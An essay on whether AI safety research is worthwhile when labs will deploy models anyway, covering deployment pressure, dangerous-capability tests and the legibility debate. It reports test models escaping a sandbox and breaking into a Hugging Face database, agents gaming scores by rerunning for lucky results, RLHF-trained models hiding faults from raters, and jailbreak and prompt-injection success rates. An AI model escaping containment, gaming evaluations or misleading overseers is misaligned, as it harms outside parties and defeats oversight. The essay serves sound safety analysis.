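# Whether to do AI safety research when labs will deploy their models anyway

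## Deployment pressure and the question it raises

Some AI safety research studies how the most capable AI systems might cause mass harm and how to prevent it. Much of this work concerns models that a company plans to deploy soon, under pressure from rivals, investors and governments. People in the field disagree about whether the work is worth doing if the company will deploy the model whatever the researchers find. Some think the research at least makes the model safer. Others argue that it can speed up the model's release, or make the release seem acceptable to people who might otherwise have stopped it.

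### Frontier models, deployment and catastrophic risk

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. In autumn 2026, examples included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Writers on AI usually call the companies that build these models labs, although the largest are now among the most valuable businesses in the world.

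*Deployment* means putting a model to real use, either by releasing it to the public or by using it inside the company that built it. Anthropic, for example, sells subscriptions to Claude, and subscribers can ask it to write software. Internal deployment often begins before any customer sees the model. According to a company filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. In April, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had overtaken its monthly staff costs, excluding stock-based pay.

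Internal use can hurt outsiders too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test, running without their usual guardrails, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public had no access to those versions. A lab that keeps a model from the public may therefore still be deploying it.

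*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of the most serious harms a model might cause or enable. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of human oversight of the model. Catastrophic-risk methods estimate or reduce the chance of such harm, and four kinds recur in the debate.

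A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that would enable mass harm. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists it among the tests that outsiders have run on the company's models. Testers in biology and cybersecurity worked with versions with and without safety mitigations, to find out what the model could do when it didn't refuse.

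Some harmful failures are too rare to show up in ordinary testing, so testers have to infer their rate from indirect signs. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in a million attempts, a tester who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure. Ten million such requests from the public would produce about ten.

A *safeguard* limits what users can get out of a model. One example is a classifier, a separate program that blocks requests that look like weapons work. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a lab might argue that its model cannot give real help with a biological weapon because the model fails the relevant tests even with its safeguards off. The lab would then present the test results and answer the obvious doubts about them.

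### Where the pressure comes from

*Deployment pressure* is the set of commercial, competitive and political reasons that push a company to deploy sooner or with fewer checks. Writers on the subject cite rivalry most. Felstead describes a possible "race to the bottom", in which the labs would all be better off if they all took care, but each believes it gains by pressing ahead. A later section covers formal models that make this precise. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that safety research has large up-front costs while many of its benefits spill over to competitors, so labs will tend to underinvest in it. Trout works for an AI insurer and argues for insurance as a remedy. Felstead and Trout both argue from incentives, and neither establishes how strong the effect is.

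Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed on 26 October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, its later amendments, and press accounts of both now provide figures on one lab's incentives. More than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That number somewhat overstates the revenue a delay would cost, since customers who moved to a newer Claude model might otherwise have kept paying for the older one. But it does suggest how quickly a lab's best-selling product becomes outdated.

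Financial Express reports in *Anthropic IPO* that by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion. Anthropic can end some of its contracts early. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, give the example of a deal with SpaceX that it can end from 2027 at 90 days' notice. Under the other contracts, it must pay whether or not it uses the computing power. Its income depends largely on how much customers use its models, so a quarter with little use would reduce its revenue but not these payments.

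Customers can also leave easily. Muppidi and Hirsch note that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, and that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical use, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) cites a Reuters source as saying that OpenAI told investors its own growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra.

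Some customers look for a lower price instead. Yeni Şafak reports that open models, which anyone can download, handled 13 percent of text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. If cheap models are taking over routine work, a lab that charges high prices has more reason to keep offering something the cheap ones can't match.

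The stock market is another source of pressure. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to list its shares. It raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI may follow in 2027. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable models, and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

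Anthropic's legal structure offers some protection from impatient shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and its seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes. That structure doesn't protect it from rivals, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that the company won't slow down alone. Some commercial pressure also favors safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned its brand and results could suffer if it managed AI risks badly.

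Competition with China adds a political reason to hurry. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the Trump administration has regulated AI lightly, arguing that the United States must stay ahead. Officials fear that a Chinese lead would give China geopolitical and military influence. There is also commercial competition. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones. A lab that thinks its lead is that short will expect to lose much of it during a long round of testing.

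### The cut in OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough work and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Some testers had less than a week, compared with about six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

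The sources attributed the cut to OpenAI's desire to keep pace with its competitors Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI was testing o3 at the time. Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to a person quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, so a test of a few days at the same pace would have missed them.

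OpenAI replied that the pace had changed because automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that testers were evaluating checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models.

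The reply is partly fair. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and six months of slower work isn't obviously better. But automation helps less with tests that need custom data, outside experts and fine-tuning (training the model further on specialised material to see what a determined misuser could get it to do). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested only older, less capable models this way. OpenAI responded that no common standard requires such testing, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly.

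The press accounts of the episode all go back to one newspaper and its mostly anonymous sources. The explanation of OpenAI's motives is only those sources' view, but it fits the timing. OpenAI released GPT-4 when Anthropic was just launching its first Claude, and by 2025 several labs were competing to release comparable models.

OpenAI has since said that it has given outside testers early checkpoints, versions with fewer mitigations and, in several cases, direct access to the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both pledged early access for third-party safety evaluators. How much time evaluators get will depend on how early the access comes and whether the release date can move. State laws don't determine this. California's SB 53, for instance, makes large developers publish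 information about their safety practices, but Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that such laws don't require the practices to meet a minimum standard of quality.

### The choice and the "anyway" premise

Deployment pressure leaves researchers, funders and evaluators with a decision. A researcher can build better tests for biological-weapons skills or work on something else. A funder can pay for those tests or for a campaign to slow development down. If a lab offers an evaluator a few days with a new model, the evaluator can accept, refuse, or ask for more time and the right to publish. Given that the lab will probably deploy the model anyway, is it better to do the safety work, to do it only on certain conditions, or to withhold it?

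A little notation helps to show what the answer depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a lab deploys a certain model if nobody does the safety work, and let *h* be the expected harm if it does deploy. With the work, these become *p′* and *h′*. The work lowers expected harm when

*p′* × *h′* < *p* × *h*.

If the work leaves the probability of deployment unchanged, any reduction in harm is a gain. If it raises that probability from 80 to 90 percent, the harm from a deployed model has to fall by more than a ninth, or about 11 percent, before anyone is safer. (This leaves out the benefits of deployment, its timing, and the reactions of other labs, all of which people also argue about.)

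The "anyway" premise is that labs will deploy their models regardless of what safety research finds or whether anyone does it. Anthropic used similar reasoning about its competitors in 2026, when it gave up its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, quotes the company's argument that a pause by one developer while others moved forward "could result in a world that is less safe". Labs withheld some releases that year, so the premise is at best a generalisation.

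The premise also contains two claims. The first is that labs ignore research findings, so a bad test result doesn't stop or delay a model. If this is false, research is worth more than the premise implies, because a bad result can keep a dangerous model out of use. The second is that labs would deploy just the same if nobody had done the research. If this is false, the research may help a release go ahead, and the people who could supply it have some leverage. A lab might well disregard bad results and still need good ones to show customers and regulators, so evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

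People who at least partly accept that labs will deploy their models anyway often conclude that rigorous work on catastrophic risk is worth doing, because a lab will do less harm deploying a model with that work than without it. Critics argue that the work can do more harm than good by speeding up deployment or making it seem acceptable to people who might have prevented it. Others would decide case by case and provide the work only if the lab accepts conditions, such as a commitment to act on the results.

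## The case for doing the research anyway

The argument for doing the research has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The lab will deploy the model, and people will use it at scale.
2. Given that use, catastrophic-risk methods lower the chance of serious harm, or the size of it.
3. The research doesn't increase deployment enough to cancel this gain.
4. So someone should do the research.

Premise 1 means that *p* is high, premise 2 that *h′* is below *h*, and premise 3 that *p′* is close to *p*. A high *p* also supports premise 3, because *p′* can't exceed 100 percent. If a lab is already 95 percent likely to deploy, the research can at worst make deployment certain, and cutting the harm by just over 5 percent would outweigh that increase. If the lab is only 50 percent likely to deploy, research that made deployment certain would have to cut the harm by more than half. So the argument appeals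 most to people who are confident that labs will deploy.

The argument still depends most on premise 3. The arithmetic covers only whether a lab deploys a particular model. Research might also bring the release forward by three months, lead the company to open the model to everyone instead of a few customers, or make the next, more capable model easier to approve. Any of these could do harm even if *p* stayed at 95 percent. This premise is also harder to find evidence for. A lab can measure how often its model refuses a dangerous request, but nobody can observe the release that would have happened without the research.

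### Why supporters expect the research to help

Supporters argue that wide deployment makes safety work more valuable, because even rare failures add up at scale. Each cut in the failure rate applies to every use.

Failure rates can fall a long way between models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker to try this on Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) reports that 58 percent of its attempts on coding tasks worked against Claude Haiku 4.5, and less than 0.1 percent against Claude Haiku 5.5. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, which may make the new one look more resistant than it is. On a separate benchmark, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 tries fell less steeply, from 83.2 to 7.1 percent. Neither comparison separates the effect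 of safety work from the effect of general improvements in the model.

The replacement argument is that refusing safety work can leave it to someone less careful. If a careful biologist turns down a job testing a model for weapons skills, the lab will probably hire someone else, who may accept shorter tests or be slower to object to a bad result. In that case, the refusal makes the testing worse without delaying the release.

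This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the research is better than none. If a less careful biologist would otherwise do the work, the careful one contributes only the difference between them. She therefore does less good than it seems, and she is also less responsible for any harm, because her replacement's work would have contributed to the release too.

The strength of this argument depends on the job. A lab can easily replace a junior engineer, but few people know enough virology to design a good test of a model's bioweapons skills. If one of them refuses, the lab may have to delay the test, do without it, or hire from another safety team, which would then be short a person. A group that refuses together is also harder to replace than one person. But a careful employee who takes the job can do things that a replacement might not. In 2025, for example, testers gave the public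 information OpenAI hadn't volunteered when they told the Financial Times about its shortened safety tests.

Supporters also argue that today's findings could help justify restraint later. *Can we safely automate alignment research* lists "generating evidence of danger" among the uses of automated safety research. A board that wants to delay a model, or a government that wants to block one, will struggle to defend the decision without evidence that the model is dangerous. On this view, research can be worth doing even when the lab ignores the results, as long as someone with the power to act sees them. A contract that keeps the results secret would remove much of this benefit.

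Finally, some safety research needs access to frontier models. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's founders started the company on this premise. The premise is plausible for failures that appear only in very capable models. For instance, a small model that can't break into a web browser is little use for testing safeguards against one that can.

But researchers can get access to a model without building it. Two outside evaluators, the nonprofit METR and Frontier Design, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The need for access is therefore a clearer reason to work with a lab than to found one, which adds another competitor to the race. Employees may still get things that outsiders don't, such as early checkpoints and the computing power to retrain them.

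### Restricted cyber functions in GPT-6 Astra

Two releases from September 2026 show what catastrophic-risk methods can change in a deployed model. One is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI announced that its early tests couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

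OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that further tests settled the matter. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it escaped a hardened browser's sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

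OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (code that shows how to use a flaw). OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it.

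The evidence in *Path to Astra* that these measures work comes mostly from OpenAI's own tests. The company mentions outside red-teamers, who try to get past the safeguards, but doesn't name them there. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave a model the chance to attack nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI had drawn on the break-in when it designed Astra's safeguards, so this result may be weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations.

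Supporting premise 2 requires comparing Astra with and without its safeguards, but these figures compare Astra with an older model. The share of jailbreaks that worked fell by about four-fifths, from 41 to 8.5 percent, but a successful jailbreak now gives the attacker a more capable model. If each success did five times as much damage, the gain would disappear. The limit on access is stronger evidence, since most criminals can't use a function that OpenAI gives only to vetted testers, as long as the refusals hold for everyone else. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including by people defending their own systems.

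The case is less helpful for premise 3. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to permit release under its framework, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on 3 September. Under that framework, the work that limited what users could do with Astra was also a condition of releasing the model. If OpenAI would have released Astra without that work, the work made Astra's users and everyone else safer, but if OpenAI would have held Astra back, the work also contributed to the release.

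### Biological safeguards in Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which normally take rare expertise to make. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026).

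Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards in its products. Expert red-teamers found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic concluded that such a model couldn't substitute for scarce human experts.

Anthropic nevertheless deployed Opus 5.5 with two layers of protection. Classifiers check conversations in real time for attempts to get help with known weapons. A broader set of safeguards restricts dual-use biology, research that people could use for good or harm. Biologists whose work the safeguards obstruct can apply for verified access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

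The test results seem to have affected which safeguards Anthropic used. The company judged Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from the same month, to be much worse than Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons, and gave it only the narrower safeguards. If Anthropic had ignored its tests, it would have had little reason to treat the two models differently.

The biological findings received less outside checking than the release announcement might suggest. METR's tests supported Anthropic's conclusion about a different risk, the automation of AI research. A group called MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the CB-2 rating of Claude Mythos 5.1, the earlier model to which Anthropic compared Opus 5.5, and highlighted how much the rating depended on labor-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are hard for outsiders to repeat, and a lab in a hurry may be tempted to cut them.

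Safeguards can also change after a release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened the model's filters in August because they had stopped too much harmless work. This cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent, but Anthropic kept the ban on dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio, an outside group, now tracks such changes. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests with 542 expert-written prompts, which range from topics that could contribute to a catastrophe to ordinary biology. Most models' scores barely changed between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent.

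The two releases support a modest version of premise 2. The tests identified particular dangers, and each company restricted the related functions. Neither company has shown how much harm this prevents. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations can't find every failure before deployment.

### Automated safety research

A lab under pressure to release is more likely to adopt a safety fix if it is quick and cheap. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had AI agents try to find such fixes. The researchers did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic and chose ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions.

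| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it processes |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true, when under pressure |
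| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and then tried again. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behavior.

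The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model gives honest answers 60 percent of the time and training raises this to 80 percent, the method has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean drops to zero if one benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing one narrow version of the problem. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

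For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated adversarial conversations, the improved models did better on almost every failure.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

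The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The agents could test a method, see its score and revise it, while the humans submitted an idea with no chance to improve it. The agents' result is also exaggerated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The comparison is more informative about cost. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors that trained the models.

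In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours the checkpoint scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Outsiders couldn't have run this experiment without Anthropic's help, so it supports the argument about frontier access. The main experiments count against that argument, since they used open models small enough for a university to train.

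Chen and colleagues list several limits. Their method works only on failures that a benchmark or automated audit can measure, and those measurements imperfectly predict behavior in real use. They didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their 28 researchers may not represent the best in the field. Their check for lost abilities could miss a drop of around ten points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, though within the margin of error.

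For catastrophic risk, the first of these limits matters most. Some of the ten failures, such as social bias, have little to do with mass harm, while a dangerous failure that is new or very rare may have no benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that on hard-to-check tasks, research done by AIs will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that people may combine even correct results into overconfident safety assessments. It adds that the remaining errors will tend to be those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen and colleagues' monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Usually an agent had just re-run the same model until chance produced a better score. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might.

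### The objection that other work would do more good

Someone who spends three years building tests for weapons skills could instead have advised a regulator or campaigned for a rule that limits the pace of development at every competing lab. Critics point out that "better than none" ignores these options. Even if all three premises are true, they show only that the research does some good. To show that a particular person should do it, the argument also needs the premise that nothing else she could do would reduce harm more.

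Invented numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose a lab is 80 percent likely to deploy a model, and a research project would cut the harm from the deployed model by 10 percent. Expected harm then falls by 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent of *h*. Suppose the same effort spent on policy has a 5 percent chance of producing a rule that lowers the probability of deployment from 80 to 40 percent. The expected gain at that lab is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent of *h*. If the rule covers four similar labs, the total is also 8 percent. A small change in any of these guesses would put one option ahead, and publishing the research might also help other labs.

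Supporters reply that people can't easily switch between research and policy work. A virologist who is excellent at designing tests may be a mediocre lobbyist, and expertise like hers is rarer on a lab's evaluation team than persuasive skill is in politics. They add that policy depends on research. A law that requires special safeguards for dangerous models needs a way to identify them, and the tests behind Astra's Critical rating are one attempt to provide it.

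This reply defends the virologist well, but it is weaker for a funder, who can move money from testing to policy far more easily than a scientist can change careers. Policy doesn't always need the research, since a government could limit the computing power that labs use for training without testing any model for weapons skills. If agents can fix well-measured failures for a few dollars an hour, a human doing the same work adds less than before. The case for human researchers is then strongest on problems that have no good benchmark, and in building those benchmarks.

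## The objection that safety research brings deployment forward

The case for doing the research anyway depends most on the premise that the research doesn't increase deployment enough to cancel the safety gain. Some critics think this is false. If a lab is holding a model back because of a fault, fixing the fault also removes the reason for the delay.

### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, turned this worry into a general argument about which problems researchers should choose. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a matter of degree, but he treats the two groups as separate to keep the argument simple:

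1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem looks unsolved to them.
2. They may well deploy it while illegible problems remain, because they don't know about those problems or don't understand them.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and deployment comes sooner.
4. That leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.

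Suppose that researchers will need three years to solve the legible problems and five to solve the illegible ones, and that a lab will release a powerful system as soon as the legible ones are solved. People will then use the system for two years before the illegible problems are solved. If extra researchers finish the legible work a year early, that period grows to three years.

Dai is mainly concerned with AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general, and with threats to humanity's survival. He could accept that a biological safeguard makes this year's model safer and still think the safeguard work does harm overall.

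His examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon and one that announces a wish to wipe out humanity. The biological safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 address the first of these. Dai hesitated to give examples of illegible problems, because readers who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it, but he later listed several in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*. One is that people who gain enormous power through AI may become corrupt. Another is that AI systems may manipulate people without anyone intending it. A third is that competition for status may have strongly shaped human moral beliefs, which would make them a risky guide for a very powerful AI.

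Dai concludes that the most valuable work is to make illegible problems legible. He ranks this above solving legible problems, which speeds up deployment, and above trying to solve illegible ones directly. A lab that didn't recognise an illegible problem would probably not use a solution to it, even if a researcher found one. Once leaders recognise the problem, they have a reason to hold the system back until someone solves it, so Dai considers making it legible almost as good as solving it.

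This argument would change what people work on. After reading it, one commenter reported caring slightly less about protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* wrote that people doing alignment work inside labs are almost by definition working on legible problems, unless they are trying to explain illegible ones to their colleagues.

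It isn't always clear whether a problem is legible or illegible. As another commenter pointed out, many technical safety researchers believe that company executives don't yet understand the problems they work on. If the researchers are right, much of the work that Dai would discourage is on problems that are still illegible to those executives. A problem can also become legible slowly, and trying to solve it while it is only half understood may be a good way to show others that it is real. Dai thinks that working directly on a problem can go from helpful to harmful once leaders understand it, if other illegible problems remain.

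Dai doubts that anyone can make all the problems on his list legible to decision-makers. He suggests that it may be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so a decision based only on the visible ones is very risky. This argument is easier to explain than a dozen philosophical problems. But it gives leaders no obvious point at which to stop waiting, since the same warning would apply however many problems researchers had solved.

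### Safety techniques that make models more useful

Research can also speed up deployment by improving the product. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) described a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't much use. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and its developer has a strong incentive to deploy it. Krueger imagines a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths. The developer's own risk of dying is only one in a million, so a selfish developer might think this a good deal.

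The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers developed the method partly as a step toward controlling more powerful systems. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever.

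Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems without first building basic solutions. Researchers can argue in the abstract about how RLHF will fail, but they learn more by building a system and studying it. Several more ambitious proposals use the same technical parts as RLHF. In *debate*, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer that the person couldn't check alone. The model still learns from expensive human judgements, as in RLHF.

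Dai anticipated this defence. He restates it as the claim that solving an illegible problem, such as aligning systems whose work people can't easily check, may require solving legible problems first. He would question how much the illegible problem depends on the legible ones, and ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Christiano also thinks critics exaggerate the commercial effect. He argues that labs could have achieved nearly the same results without RLHF by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

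In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI progress as about $10 billion of investment, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface, the easy access and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the investment that followed ChatGPT would go more directly into building powerful AI and might intensify the race between Google and Microsoft.

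These are estimates for ChatGPT as a whole, and nobody in the discussion could isolate the contribution of RLHF. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference in quality modest. The models may also have differed in their other training data. The critic pointed instead to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behavior made it much less viable as a product. But the claim that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF was another commenter's guess, and Microsoft may simply have trained it badly.

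Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only slightly but do much more to prevent bad ones. RLHF would then matter more to deployment than its effect on average quality suggests, since a few embarrassing answers can keep a company from releasing a chatbot.

Another critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That is fair, but an earlier start helps product teams as well as safety researchers, so its value depends on how much the safety researchers gained from it. Christiano concedes that most of the research that built on RLHF didn't work well with models the size of GPT-3 and began working only later. Safety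 researchers might therefore have waited for others to develop the method and spent the time on something else.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth worries that work on easily noticed problems makes hard-to-notice ones worse, which concerns him more than false confidence speeding up deployment. His main example is RLHF. Raters reward answers that look good, including some that are bad in ways they can't detect, so a model may learn to hide its faults. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. They can also have poorly informed raters train a model and better-informed raters check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers.

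### Uneven adoption

Some safety research makes a lab slower. It may show that a model needs another month of tests or a safeguard that blocks paying customers. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post on the EA Forum from 2026, argues that this too can backfire, because only careful labs will accept the delay. (*P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The argument has four premises:

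- Labs with more capable AI improve it faster than labs with less capable AI.
- Cautious labs, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe that kills everyone.
- Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs will adopt more of the standards that outside safety research recommends than reckless labs will.

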